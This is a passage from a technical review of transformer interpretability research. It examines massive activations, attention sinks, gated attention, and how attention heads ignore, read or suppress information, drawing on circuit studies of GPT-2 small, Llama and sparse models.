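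The scores give little support for the researchers' interpretation that the model compensates by moving read-blindness to whichever projections remain free. When the value projection had to read the massive coordinates, the other projections' scores stayed almost the same, and the query score fell slightly. The remaining blindness was where the original model already had it. Only the key projection's score clearly increased, from 0.55 to 0.63, after the researchers fixed the MLP's input matrices.

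Fixing those matrices reduced the peak by 70 percent, but the amplifier explains the drop more simply than read-blindness does. An amplifier needs input matrices trained to respond strongly to the trigger direction, and random matrices do not respond that way. Sun and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 3,818 to 688, when they replaced the MLPs with linear layers, which cannot multiply two readings. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that part of the 70 percent drop may come from having fewer trainable parameters.

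Perplexity also improved when two of the model's largest matrices kept their random starting values. This suggests that the original model was undertrained or poorly tuned, so the results may not apply to released models.

If the retrained models kept their normalisation gains, the gains could shrink the massive coordinates before the value projection, and the merged matrix would not be orthogonal. Even when the stacked matrix is orthogonal, each head still has a large null space of its own. No version opened all the projections at once, so the experiments cannot show whether massive activations would survive if every layer had to read them.

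### Does training maintain the low weights?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also looked at when the low weights appear. They took the coordinates that were massive at the end of training and traced them back through 21 saved versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model. The MLP input matrices' erasure scores separated massive from ordinary coordinates by step 2,300, and the amplifiers' gains did so by step 4,500. The researchers point out that this order does not prove that one causes the other. It also doesn't show whether the low weights came before the activations grew large.

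They then measured the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move away from their trained values. They moved the weights for each coordinate in 64 random directions. The curvature was higher for massive coordinates than for ordinary ones in the value projection and the MLP's input matrices, but lower in the output matrices. They take this as evidence that training actively maintains the read-blindness.

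High curvature would be expected whether or not the model benefits from a low weight. Changing a weight by ε changes the output by ε times the weight's input, so the curvature grows roughly with the square of the input. The large inputs could also be why the weights are low, since even a small unsuitable weight would do a lot of damage. In that case, read-blindness would be a result of massive activations and could not explain how they arise.

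Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, describe a related effect, though they did not study massive activations. The gradient of a matrix that reads from the residual stream is a sum of products, each containing an input vector, so the largest input directions shape the matrix's updates under any training objective. When they compared 14 fine-tuned models with the originals, the share of the change to query and key matrices that lay in the main input directions was, on average, about twice what chance would predict.

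#### Effects on gradients

Massive activations may also be useful during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) points out that gradients travel back along attention weights, so if a thousand later tokens attend to the first token, its value vector receives gradients from all of them. In the models the paper tested, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

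RMSNorm divides by the size of its input in both the forward and backward passes, so a token with a very long residual vector passes back a much smaller gradient. To test whether massive activations grow for this reason, Chen and colleagues trained models with a component that weakens the gradients flowing back through the value vectors. The sinks remained but the massive activations shrank. The same happened in a control that changed only the gradients, which is strong evidence that gradients at the sink help produce massive activations.

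McClendon and colleagues tested the same relationship by removing large coordinates from the sink token one at a time. Whichever coordinate they removed, the gradient changed roughly in inverse proportion to the token's overall size. The coordinates that become massive differ between training runs. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, had no overlap among their top three massive coordinates. A projection's low weight on a particular coordinate therefore has to develop separately in each run.

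### Tokens that receive attention but contribute little

Researchers had noticed years earlier that a token can receive a lot of attention but have little effect on a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of transformed value vectors, they multiplied each vector's length by its attention weight. By this measure, the token that separates passages contributed little, despite its large attention weights.

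The heads that attended most to the separator tended to have the shortest vectors for it. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.34 for the start token, but only −0.06 for words. This supported an earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to add.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explained how this pattern could arise in training. They trained one-layer transformers on artificial text in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The model's single attention head did this copying. At all other characters it was dormant, attending to the start token, whose value vector was small.

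Guo and colleagues propose that a feedback loop produces both the sink and its small value vector. When a head has nothing useful to add, attending to the token with the smallest value vector harms the predictions least, so training raises that token's attention score. The more attention the token receives, the more its remaining value vector affects the predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. When they replaced softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to one, neither the sink nor the small value vector developed. In OLMo-7B, a released language model with saved training snapshots, the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000 while the sinks' attention scores rose.

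#### From low weights to small value vectors

Low weight on massive coordinates is one way to make a sink's value vector small. Suppose a single massive coordinate k holds nearly all of a token's normalised vector, and the coordinates of ordinary tokens are uncorrelated and of typical size 1. With G as the layer's Gram matrix, the squared length of the stacked value vectors is then

d G_kk for the sink, and tr G on average for an ordinary token

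The ratio of these two numbers is the coordinate's squared weight relative to the average, which also appears in the erasure score. A score of 0.75 therefore predicts a value vector 58 percent as long as an ordinary one, and a score of 0.86 predicts 40 percent. In published descriptions of sinks, the value vector is much shorter than this, with a length close to zero.

The normalisation gains could explain part of the difference. Cancellation could also contribute, because sinks usually have several massive coordinates whose contributions can cancel. For example, the toy projection with rows (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) gives zero for a sink with the massive values 800 and −600 in its first and third coordinates, because 3 × 800 − 4 × 600 = 0. Yet the two coordinates have erasure scores of 0.45 and 0.31, so each appears to be read more strongly than average.

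Sun and colleagues found that massive coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so together they form a single direction f. Scoring each coordinate separately can therefore miss what the projection does to the sink. A more informative score would use fᵀGf, with the gains merged in and a separate G for each head. McClendon and colleagues also found evidence that these coordinates work as a group. Partway through Pythia-410M's training, removing any one of the top three reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08.

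#### Dormant on one text, active on another

A head can contribute almost nothing by attending to a sink with a small value vector, but the head's weights don't determine when it does so. Guo and colleagues describe a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. Setting the head's output to zero clearly worsened predictions on code but barely affected those on Wikipedia text.

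The head's matrices, and so its null spaces, are the same in both cases. On Wikipedia text, its values may still read many features of the words, but the head gives those values almost no attention. Someone who analyzed only the value projection would wrongly conclude that these features affect the head's output on that text.

#### Heads with an explicit off switch

If heads use sinks to contribute nothing, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added gates that multiply parts of an attention layer by learned numbers between 0 and 1. They trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active at each token. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

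| Gate | Attention on first token | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

The gate on a head's output depends on the current token, so it can switch the head off at one token and leave it on at the next. This gate nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations. A gate on the values depends on the attended token instead. It can shrink a sink's value vector without any massive activation, but the head's unused attention still has to go to some token. This would explain why the value gate removed most of the massive activations but left much of the attention on the first token.

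Sun and colleagues obtained similar results with their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current token and differed between heads reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 6.4 percent and the peak activation from 3,818 to 186. Gates that were the same for every input reduced them to 41.3 percent and 1,884. When gates depend on the input, whether a head contributes depends partly on the gate's weights, so the null spaces of the head's query, key and value projections do not fully describe what it ignores.

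## Which circuit studies show heads leaving information unread?

Circuit studies trace how a model performs a task. Several have found heads that depend on one kind of information and seem unaffected by other available information. The evidence comes mostly from activation patching and from ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with an average. None of the studies of ordinary models computed a null space, so they show how heads behave on the tested inputs but not what the weights can read.

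### Grouping words by meaning, whatever their position

Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, usually written L1H5, attends to words of the same kind as the current one. At "cat" it attends to "dog" and "horse", and at "red" it attends to "blue" and "green". If the text contains no other word of that kind, the head attends to the first token.

To find out what this grouping depends on, researchers gave the model a shuffled list of words from several categories. For each word, they summed the attention to other words in its category to get P, then averaged −ln P over the list. They then replaced the output of each earlier component with its average, one component at a time. The grouping depended on the token embeddings and the first MLP. Averaging the position embeddings or the output of the first attention layer had almost no effect.

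The weights support this result. Adding a token's embedding to the first MLP's output for that embedding gives a vector with no information about position. Multiplying B = W_Qᵀ W_K by one token's vector on the left and another's on the right gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, and words of the same kind score highly with one another.

The head can therefore group words without information about their positions, but it may still respond to position in other ways. P includes all the attention within a category, so it would be the same if the head attended more to a nearby animal than to a distant one. GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so the null occupancy of the differences between them would be easy to calculate, but the analysis of L1H5 did not include this calculation. L1H5 also avoids attending to other copies of the current word, which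 requires reading the word's identity.

### Finding the right answer's label

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy that letter to the output. They attend to the letters even though the text of the answers is also available to them. Other heads collect the information about which text is correct.

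The researchers recorded these heads' queries at the final token and their keys at the four letters for 1,024 questions. They subtracted the averages and kept only the three directions with the most variation, out of the head's 128 dimensions. These three directions accounted for roughly 65 to 80 percent of the variance. Attention calculated from the compressed queries and keys had the same effect on the loss as attention from the full ones.

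The number three partly reflects the design of the experiment, because four average keys, one per letter, span at most three dimensions once their common average is subtracted. The more informative result is that the remaining 20 to 35 percent of the variance made no measurable difference. The query and key projections had already read that variance, so it does not lie in a null space, but the heads could choose among the four letters without it.

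To find out what the three directions represent, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and patched in the compressed attention again.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | Patching closed only a third to a half of the gap in loss |
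| Numbers instead of letters | The model did poorly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads were insensitive to the formatting but not to the labels. When the labels were random letters, the key for the second answer pointed in a similar direction but was shorter. The heads apparently respond to both an answer's place in the list and the particular letter. Token position probably explains little of the result, because the prompts differed in length, which put the letters at different positions.

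#### What the head does on other text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for examining heads on a wide range of text. The paper applies it to an answer-selecting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the texts that activated this head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head also selected relevant content in dialogues and in prompts that asked for the sentiment of a text, so the description "selects the correct answer" was too narrow.

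The researchers then passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key projection and looked for other features whose projections were close to it. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other settings. These features were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key projection brought them together.

This comes close to a null-space result. If two features f and g satisfy W_K f ≈ c W_K g for some number c, then

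W_K (f − c g) ≈ 0

The key projection therefore removes most of the difference between the features, once they are scaled to match. The resulting key indicates that the content is relevant but loses much of the information about why.

The study's dictionary has ten million features, so some matches would occur by chance. In a 128-dimensional space, the best match among ten million random directions would have a cosine of about 0.45. But these features shared a theme, which random matches would not. Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced that the head has a single function.

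### Queries that carry a test

Models can also select an item from a list without labels. Given "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and a request for the fruit, some heads in Llama-3.3-70B attend from the end of the prompt to "Peach". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether these heads' queries encode the criterion "is this a fruit?" They copied the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list, asking for a vehicle. If the queries encode the criterion, the model should now pick the fruit from the second list.

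The researchers used lists of objects to find 79 such heads, fewer than 2 percent of the total. They then used the same heads on other kinds of lists, always with questions the model answered correctly without intervention.

| What the question asks for | Model picks the item that passes the transferred test |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% |
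| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Word that rhymes | 4.1% |

The transfer also worked between languages and between list formats. When the 79 heads were restricted to attending only to the first token, accuracy on the object lists fell to 22.5 percent. With the same restriction on 79 random heads, accuracy was 99.6 percent.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the queries encode the test but not the items in the original list. The best evidence is that the transfer still succeeded in 80 percent of cases when the original list contained no correct answer, so the query doesn't need to contain an answer. But it could still contain information about the original items that has no effect after the transfer, because nothing in the new list matches it.

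One piece of extra information in the queries, the order of the list, did affect the results. When a transfer failed, the model sometimes picked the item in the same position as the original answer, such as the third. Averaging the queries over prompts with the answer in different positions removed this information and raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points.

The heads may be able to read sound despite their low score for rhymes. The researchers chose them for their effect on object lists, and the sound of a word may not have been present in its residual vector at these layers. Missing information explains part of the lower score for nationality, which rose from 50.4 to 62.5 percent when the prompt first told the model to recall each person's nationality.

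#### The same heads when the question comes first

If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads and store the result in that item's residual vectors. To test this, the researchers replaced those vectors with vectors for the same words taken from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.1 percent when the question came first but stayed at 96.1 percent when it came last.

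Transferring queries between prompts that begin with the question had almost no effect. But when the researchers moved queries from such a prompt into one that ends with the question, 39.8 percent of the transfers succeeded. The queries therefore still carried the test, but the model mostly used the stored results. As with Guo and colleagues' dormant head, the null spaces are the same whether the question comes first or last.

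The study analysed the weights in one experiment, splitting each head's matrix B into its singular components and searching for those that carry the test. Transferring only the selected components of the 79 heads succeeded in 76.6 percent of cases on object lists. The components left out do not form a null space, because the projections also read them.

### Following the order instead of the name

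*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* found heads that locate a word by its place in a story. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B then has to name what one of them believes a container holds. The study reports that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second and uses these marks to find the answer.

The evidence comes from patching the final token's residual vector from one story into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the other story, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers patched in the vector from the tea story at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea".

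Between layers 34 and 52, then, the final token carries the drink's place in the story but not yet its name. The heads that form queries from this vector aren't ignoring the name, because the vector doesn't contain it. The drink's own token carries both. Its keys must depend on the place, since a query formed from the patched vector matches "beer" even though the vector comes from a story about tea. Its values carry the name, as in the example with the boxes.

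The study ranked heads by how strongly they read the relevant subspaces, and the top heads were in the later layers. The ranking has no chance baseline, but one is easy to calculate. For a random k-dimensional subspace, the expected squared size of a head's block is k/d times the sum of the squared entries in that head's part of the normalised matrix. A head well below this value would read less of the subspace than expected by chance.

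Such a result might not carry over to other texts. The researchers repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs. The final token again encoded the answer's place in the story, but in a significantly different subspace. A head could therefore have high null occupancy for order measured on one set of stories and still read order in the other.

### Matching sounds as well as tokens

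Luger and colleagues describe an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can match sounds as well as repeated tokens. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Using query-key attribution, they traced much of the attention score to a match between two features, one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

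This head accepts a match in sound when the tokens differ, but it may still give extra weight to identical tokens. In the same text, it also attended from the "m" in "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", which is ordinary induction. One could test for the extra weight by replacing "dream" first with "team" and then with "gleam" itself, and comparing the attention.

Another head in the study shows why such tests should cover many inputs. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. Both its attention patterns and its query-key attributions suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

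### When most weights are exactly zero

If enough of a model's weights are zero, a researcher can see what a head ignores by looking at its weight matrices. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models on Python code at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

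One of their circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP writes two signals to separate coordinates of the residual stream. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 reads the first signal with its key and the second with its value, and its query is constant at the end of the string. The type of quotation mark therefore affects what the head copies but not where it attends.

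The full circuit has nine connections. None of them links the quote type to the key, so we don't need a threshold to decide whether the gain is small enough to ignore. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all. The other 32 play no part in closing strings, so the components can read more than this task requires.

Sparsity aligns most of the null space with single coordinates but does not make it much larger. With a width of 2,048 and a head dimension of 16, which most of the models used, every key projection has a null space of at least 2,032 dimensions, sparse or not. If each of the projection's 16 rows has four nonzero weights, for instance, it reads at most 64 coordinates, so at least 1,984 of its columns are all zeros. This alignment is most useful when each feature has its own coordinate. Gao and colleagues found that many did, but in more complex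 tasks some concepts were still spread over several coordinates.

#### Predicting mistakes from what a head ignores

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads has a query close to zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to every token. Its value picks out opening brackets, and the average of these values indicates how deeply the list is nested.

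A head that works this way cannot distinguish opening brackets that belong to the current list from those that don't. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model, and it did. They also predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, which happened even in dense models of similar ability. Such predictions are a stronger test than ablation on the original task because they concern inputs on which ignoring the information leads to a wrong answer.

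#### The limits of sparse models

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

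Knowing which weights are zero also doesn't explain the nonzero ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single nonzero weights and had a language model describe the texts on which each one mattered. They accepted a description only if it also held on new text. They found acceptable descriptions for 15 and 9.6 percent of the sampled weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. They tested only MLP weights. If attention weights are similar, one could list everything a sparse head does not read but explain only a small part of what it does.

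It is unclear whether heads in ordinary models ignore the same things. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from a dense one. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. This suggests that the two models represent quote type in corresponding ways, but it doesn't test what any head in the dense model ignores.

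### What would make ignoring deliberate?

A head can deliberately ignore information only in the sense that training favoured weights that don't read it. Showing this requires a comparison with what the head would have left unread anyway. The table lists the main comparison in each study.

| Case | Null space computed? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| L1H5 | No | Other heads in the same model |
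| Lieberum and colleagues | No | Full queries and keys, and changed prompts |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | No | Random heads and other known types of head |
| *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* | No, but it measured how strongly heads read a subspace | Other heads in the same model |
| Luger and colleagues | No, but they compared features after projection | Another head in the same model |
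| Gao and colleagues | Not needed for single coordinates | Dense models with similar loss |

These comparisons help show that a head has a special function, but they don't show that training reduced the head's response to the information it ignores. Showing that would require comparisons with random subspaces, untrained models or training checkpoints. Wang used all three to map links between components, but not to study features such as position or sound. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared massive coordinates with ordinary ones and tracked them across a model's checkpoints.

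A random subspace used for comparison should have the same number of dimensions as the feature. In GPT-2 small, the expected null occupancy is 91.7 percent regardless of dimension, but the standard deviation falls from 1.4 percentage points for a single direction to 0.3 for 20 dimensions. If the position vectors varied along 20 dimensions, a null occupancy of 93 percent would be more than four standard deviations above chance, compared with about one for a single direction.

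An untrained model adds little to the study of one learned feature, because its weights are random and measuring them against the trained model's feature gives much the same baseline as a random subspace. Training checkpoints are more useful because they show the order in which changes happened. If a head reads a feature at first and its response later falls below chance, training has reduced that response. If the response stayed at chance throughout, the head ignores the feature only as much as it ignores most directions.

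A single training run can also produce a pattern by accident. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models from three random starting points at each of five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90 percent zeros, so researchers can check whether a finding recurs. The subspaces and head numbers will differ between runs, so the check has to match heads by function.

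Even a consistent fall during training would not show that reading the feature does harm. Gao and colleagues' training rule keeps only the largest weights, so it can set a weight to zero even when reading the feature would help a little, if other weights are more useful. The direct test is to make the head read the feature, continue training and see whether the loss rises or the head stops reading it again. In the closest experiment so far, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forced value projections to read massive coordinates. Perplexity hardly changed when the projections could still learn, so the experiment gives little evidence that the model needed to ignore those coordinates.

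## When a head avoids a token, is information unread or suppressed?

In the best-studied cases, a head that gives a token almost no attention avoids it because of something the head reads, even though it can look as if the head ignores the token. A feature in the key projection's null space could not produce this selectivity, because it cannot make a token gain or lose attention.

### The indirect-object circuit

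GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads add the same information by another route.
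2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
3. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read the copied information with their queries. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The vector at the first "John" cannot depend on later tokens, so it does not encode that the name is repeated. The name movers' queries must therefore carry that information, and their keys must carry something that distinguishes the first "John" from "Mary", such as the name itself or its position in the sentence.

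The name movers' value projections also read "John". Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices, and the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 percent of cases. These heads would therefore copy "John" if they attended to it.

To test the second step, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only in the input to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads had been keeping attention away from "John".

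These heads can pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it because earlier heads have already copied that position to the second "John". Someone who examined only what these heads take from the first "John" would wrongly conclude that its position does not affect them.

#### Position and name

The S-inhibition heads output two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from altered sentences. The table shows the resulting logit difference, which is positive when the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one.

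| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If s_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and s_name is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the logit difference is approximately

2.31 s_pos + 0.99 s_name

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals point to the other name, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal is probably relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference when the distance between the two occurrences of "John" stayed the same.

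If the circuit works this way, the model should make more mistakes when the text mentions Mary a second time before John gives her the drink, because both names are then duplicates and the signal is less clear. With this extra mention, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of sentences, compared with 0.7 percent normally. Mentioning John again in the same place instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent, so the longer text was not the cause.

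The account is incomplete, though. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87 percent of the model's logit difference, but a search found groups of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model very differently.

### A signal in one or a few dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the inhibition signal occupies very little of the residual stream. They used the singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's combined value and output matrix into rank-one components, each of which can write along only one direction. They then used Elhage and colleagues' composition score to measure how strongly each component connects to the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9). The score did not reliably rank known connections above random ones when applied to whole matrices. Results for single components were much clearer, and one component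 of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

Removing the best-connected component from one head usually reduced L9H9's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14 percent. The effect is modest, but the other S-inhibition heads were still sending signals.

In a second, more informative experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of its component's direction. A large multiple of one sign made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and one of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Components outside the channel did not have this effect. Since the replacement came from the weights, it contained no information about the names in the text. The signal therefore specifies a place in the sentence, and the name mover's keys must provide the matching information.

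Merullo and colleagues also considered the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in this circuit. Patching the channel between similar sentences removed 97.5 percent of the logit difference and changed 35 percent of predictions, far more than the illusory MLP direction changed.

#### When a list is too long

The same channel operates in other texts, especially lists in which items should not repeat. To study this, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects to buy and then repeat all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object and so avoid all the others. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct.

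With more than two objects, varying one component could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then varied three components together, trying 21 values of each in every combination. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space where L9H9 attended to it most. The regions shrank with each added object and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

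Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent on lists of three. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the setting, so these results do not show that the model could do so well unaided. Even with the right position supplied, the model often failed on longer lists, which supports the view that the channel has too little room to separate many items.

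A null-space analysis would not predict these failures. The items still differ along directions that the head reads, but the differences become too small to direct attention reliably.

### The directions behind high and low attention

The connections above come from weights, so they are the same for every text. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) instead asked which directions a head uses for a particular pair of tokens. They split each attention score by singular direction and discarded as noise the largest set of contributions whose sum was zero or less. Usually at most 20 of the 64 contributions remained, and often only two or three.

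When L8H6 gave more than half its attention to one token, it usually relied on the same six or so directions. At lower attention, the contributions came from a completely different set of directions, which was also consistent. Low attention, like high attention, can thus result from specific information that the head reads.

This method also made it easier to find where a name mover's query comes from. Many heads seemed important when Franco and Crovella counted everything that earlier heads contributed to the queries of L9H9, but L8H6 and two other S-inhibition heads stood out when they counted only the directions L9H9 was using. Removing such a signal usually made the model worse at the task, and adding it a second time made it better. Randomly chosen directions served as a control. The edits were tiny, with a cosine generally above 0.999 between the residual vectors before and after. A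 feature can therefore redirect a head's attention while making up very little of the residual vector's length.

The tracing starts only from heads that attend strongly to a token, so it explains L9H9's attention to "Mary" better than its avoidance of "John".

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the directions the whole model needs for this task. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. About 9 percent of the directions were enough to reproduce the model's top prediction in 77 percent of cases. The model can largely do without the other 91 percent on these sentences, although those directions are not null.

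The analysis of the name mover L9H6 shows that one head can read several properties at once. One direction has positive values for names (3.5 on average) and negative values for actions such as "went" (−4.4). Another responds strongly to names but less to later mentions of the same name, with values in one sentence of 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second. A third responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text. This fits the toy models, in which singular vectors aligned with the features that a head had to match, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. A negative value alone does not show suppression, because its effect on the score depends on the sign of the query's matching component.

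### Lowering one name or raising the other

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether models use a single mechanism for all indirect-object sentences by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. For every token a head attends to, their method lists the signals each earlier component contributes along each singular direction. It estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight, then removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The method uses the weight instead of the score to account for competing tokens.

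In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, based on the sentence's wording. In a multilingual model, circuits also differed by language, mostly because the same components carried different signals. So heads with a fixed role can receive different information in different prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the signals L9H9 received for the two name orders had a negative cosine similarity. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that opposite signs along one direction select different names, so part of the difference between the signals may be one mechanism with its sign reversed.

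One example shows that inhibition may be a misleading name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as the second item in a parallel pair. L8H6 writes the same feature at the final "to". L9H9 then matches the feature at the two positions and attends to "Kelly". "Jack" loses attention only because "Kelly" matches the query better.

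Softmax makes these two mechanisms hard to distinguish. Suppose "John" and "Mary" each have a score of 3 and a third token has a score of 1. The table shows the attention weights after lowering John's score by 4 or raising Mary's by 4.

| Change | John | Mary | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| John's score lowered | 2% | 87% | 12% |
| Mary's score raised | 2% | 98% | 0.2% |

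John's weight falls to about 2 percent whether John's score drops or Mary's rises. The third token distinguishes the two cases, because the ratio of Mary's weight to the third token's changes only if Mary's score has risen relative to the third token's. Studies that report only the attention to the two names can show that the head reads information separating them, but not which score changed.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the interventions. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether the description fits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits the model's matrices into simpler parts, confirms that L8H6 affects the attention of L9H6 but describes the effect differently, partly as suppressing male names and promoting female ones. In a sentence about John and Mary, this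 would look the same as suppressing the repeated name.

### Heads that attend to a word and lower its probability

Suppression can also happen after a head attends. Two heads in the indirect-object circuit attend to "Mary" but make "Mary" less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of them, L10H7. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

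For this to work, the query must read the current prediction, the key must read which word a token is, and the value must pass on the word's identity with a negative effect on its logit. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the weights. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, using a token's prediction vector as the query gave that same token's key the highest score. For 84.70 percent, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The match was much weaker when they used the token's input vector as the query, so the head was not merely finding identical tokens.

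To measure how much of the head's function this explains, they kept only its negative effect on each attended word, and only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect when tested on ordinary web text, which is a much broader test than sentences about two names.

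L10H7 suppresses a token more when earlier heads predict it more strongly. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the model predicted "Mary" less strongly, and L10H7 attended to her name less and suppressed it less. This change and a similar one in L11H10 accounted for 39 percent of the model's recovery. The direction that represents the prediction "Mary" explained only part of the change, because the heads also read information at right angles to it. A null-space analysis of that one direction would therefore underestimate what they read.

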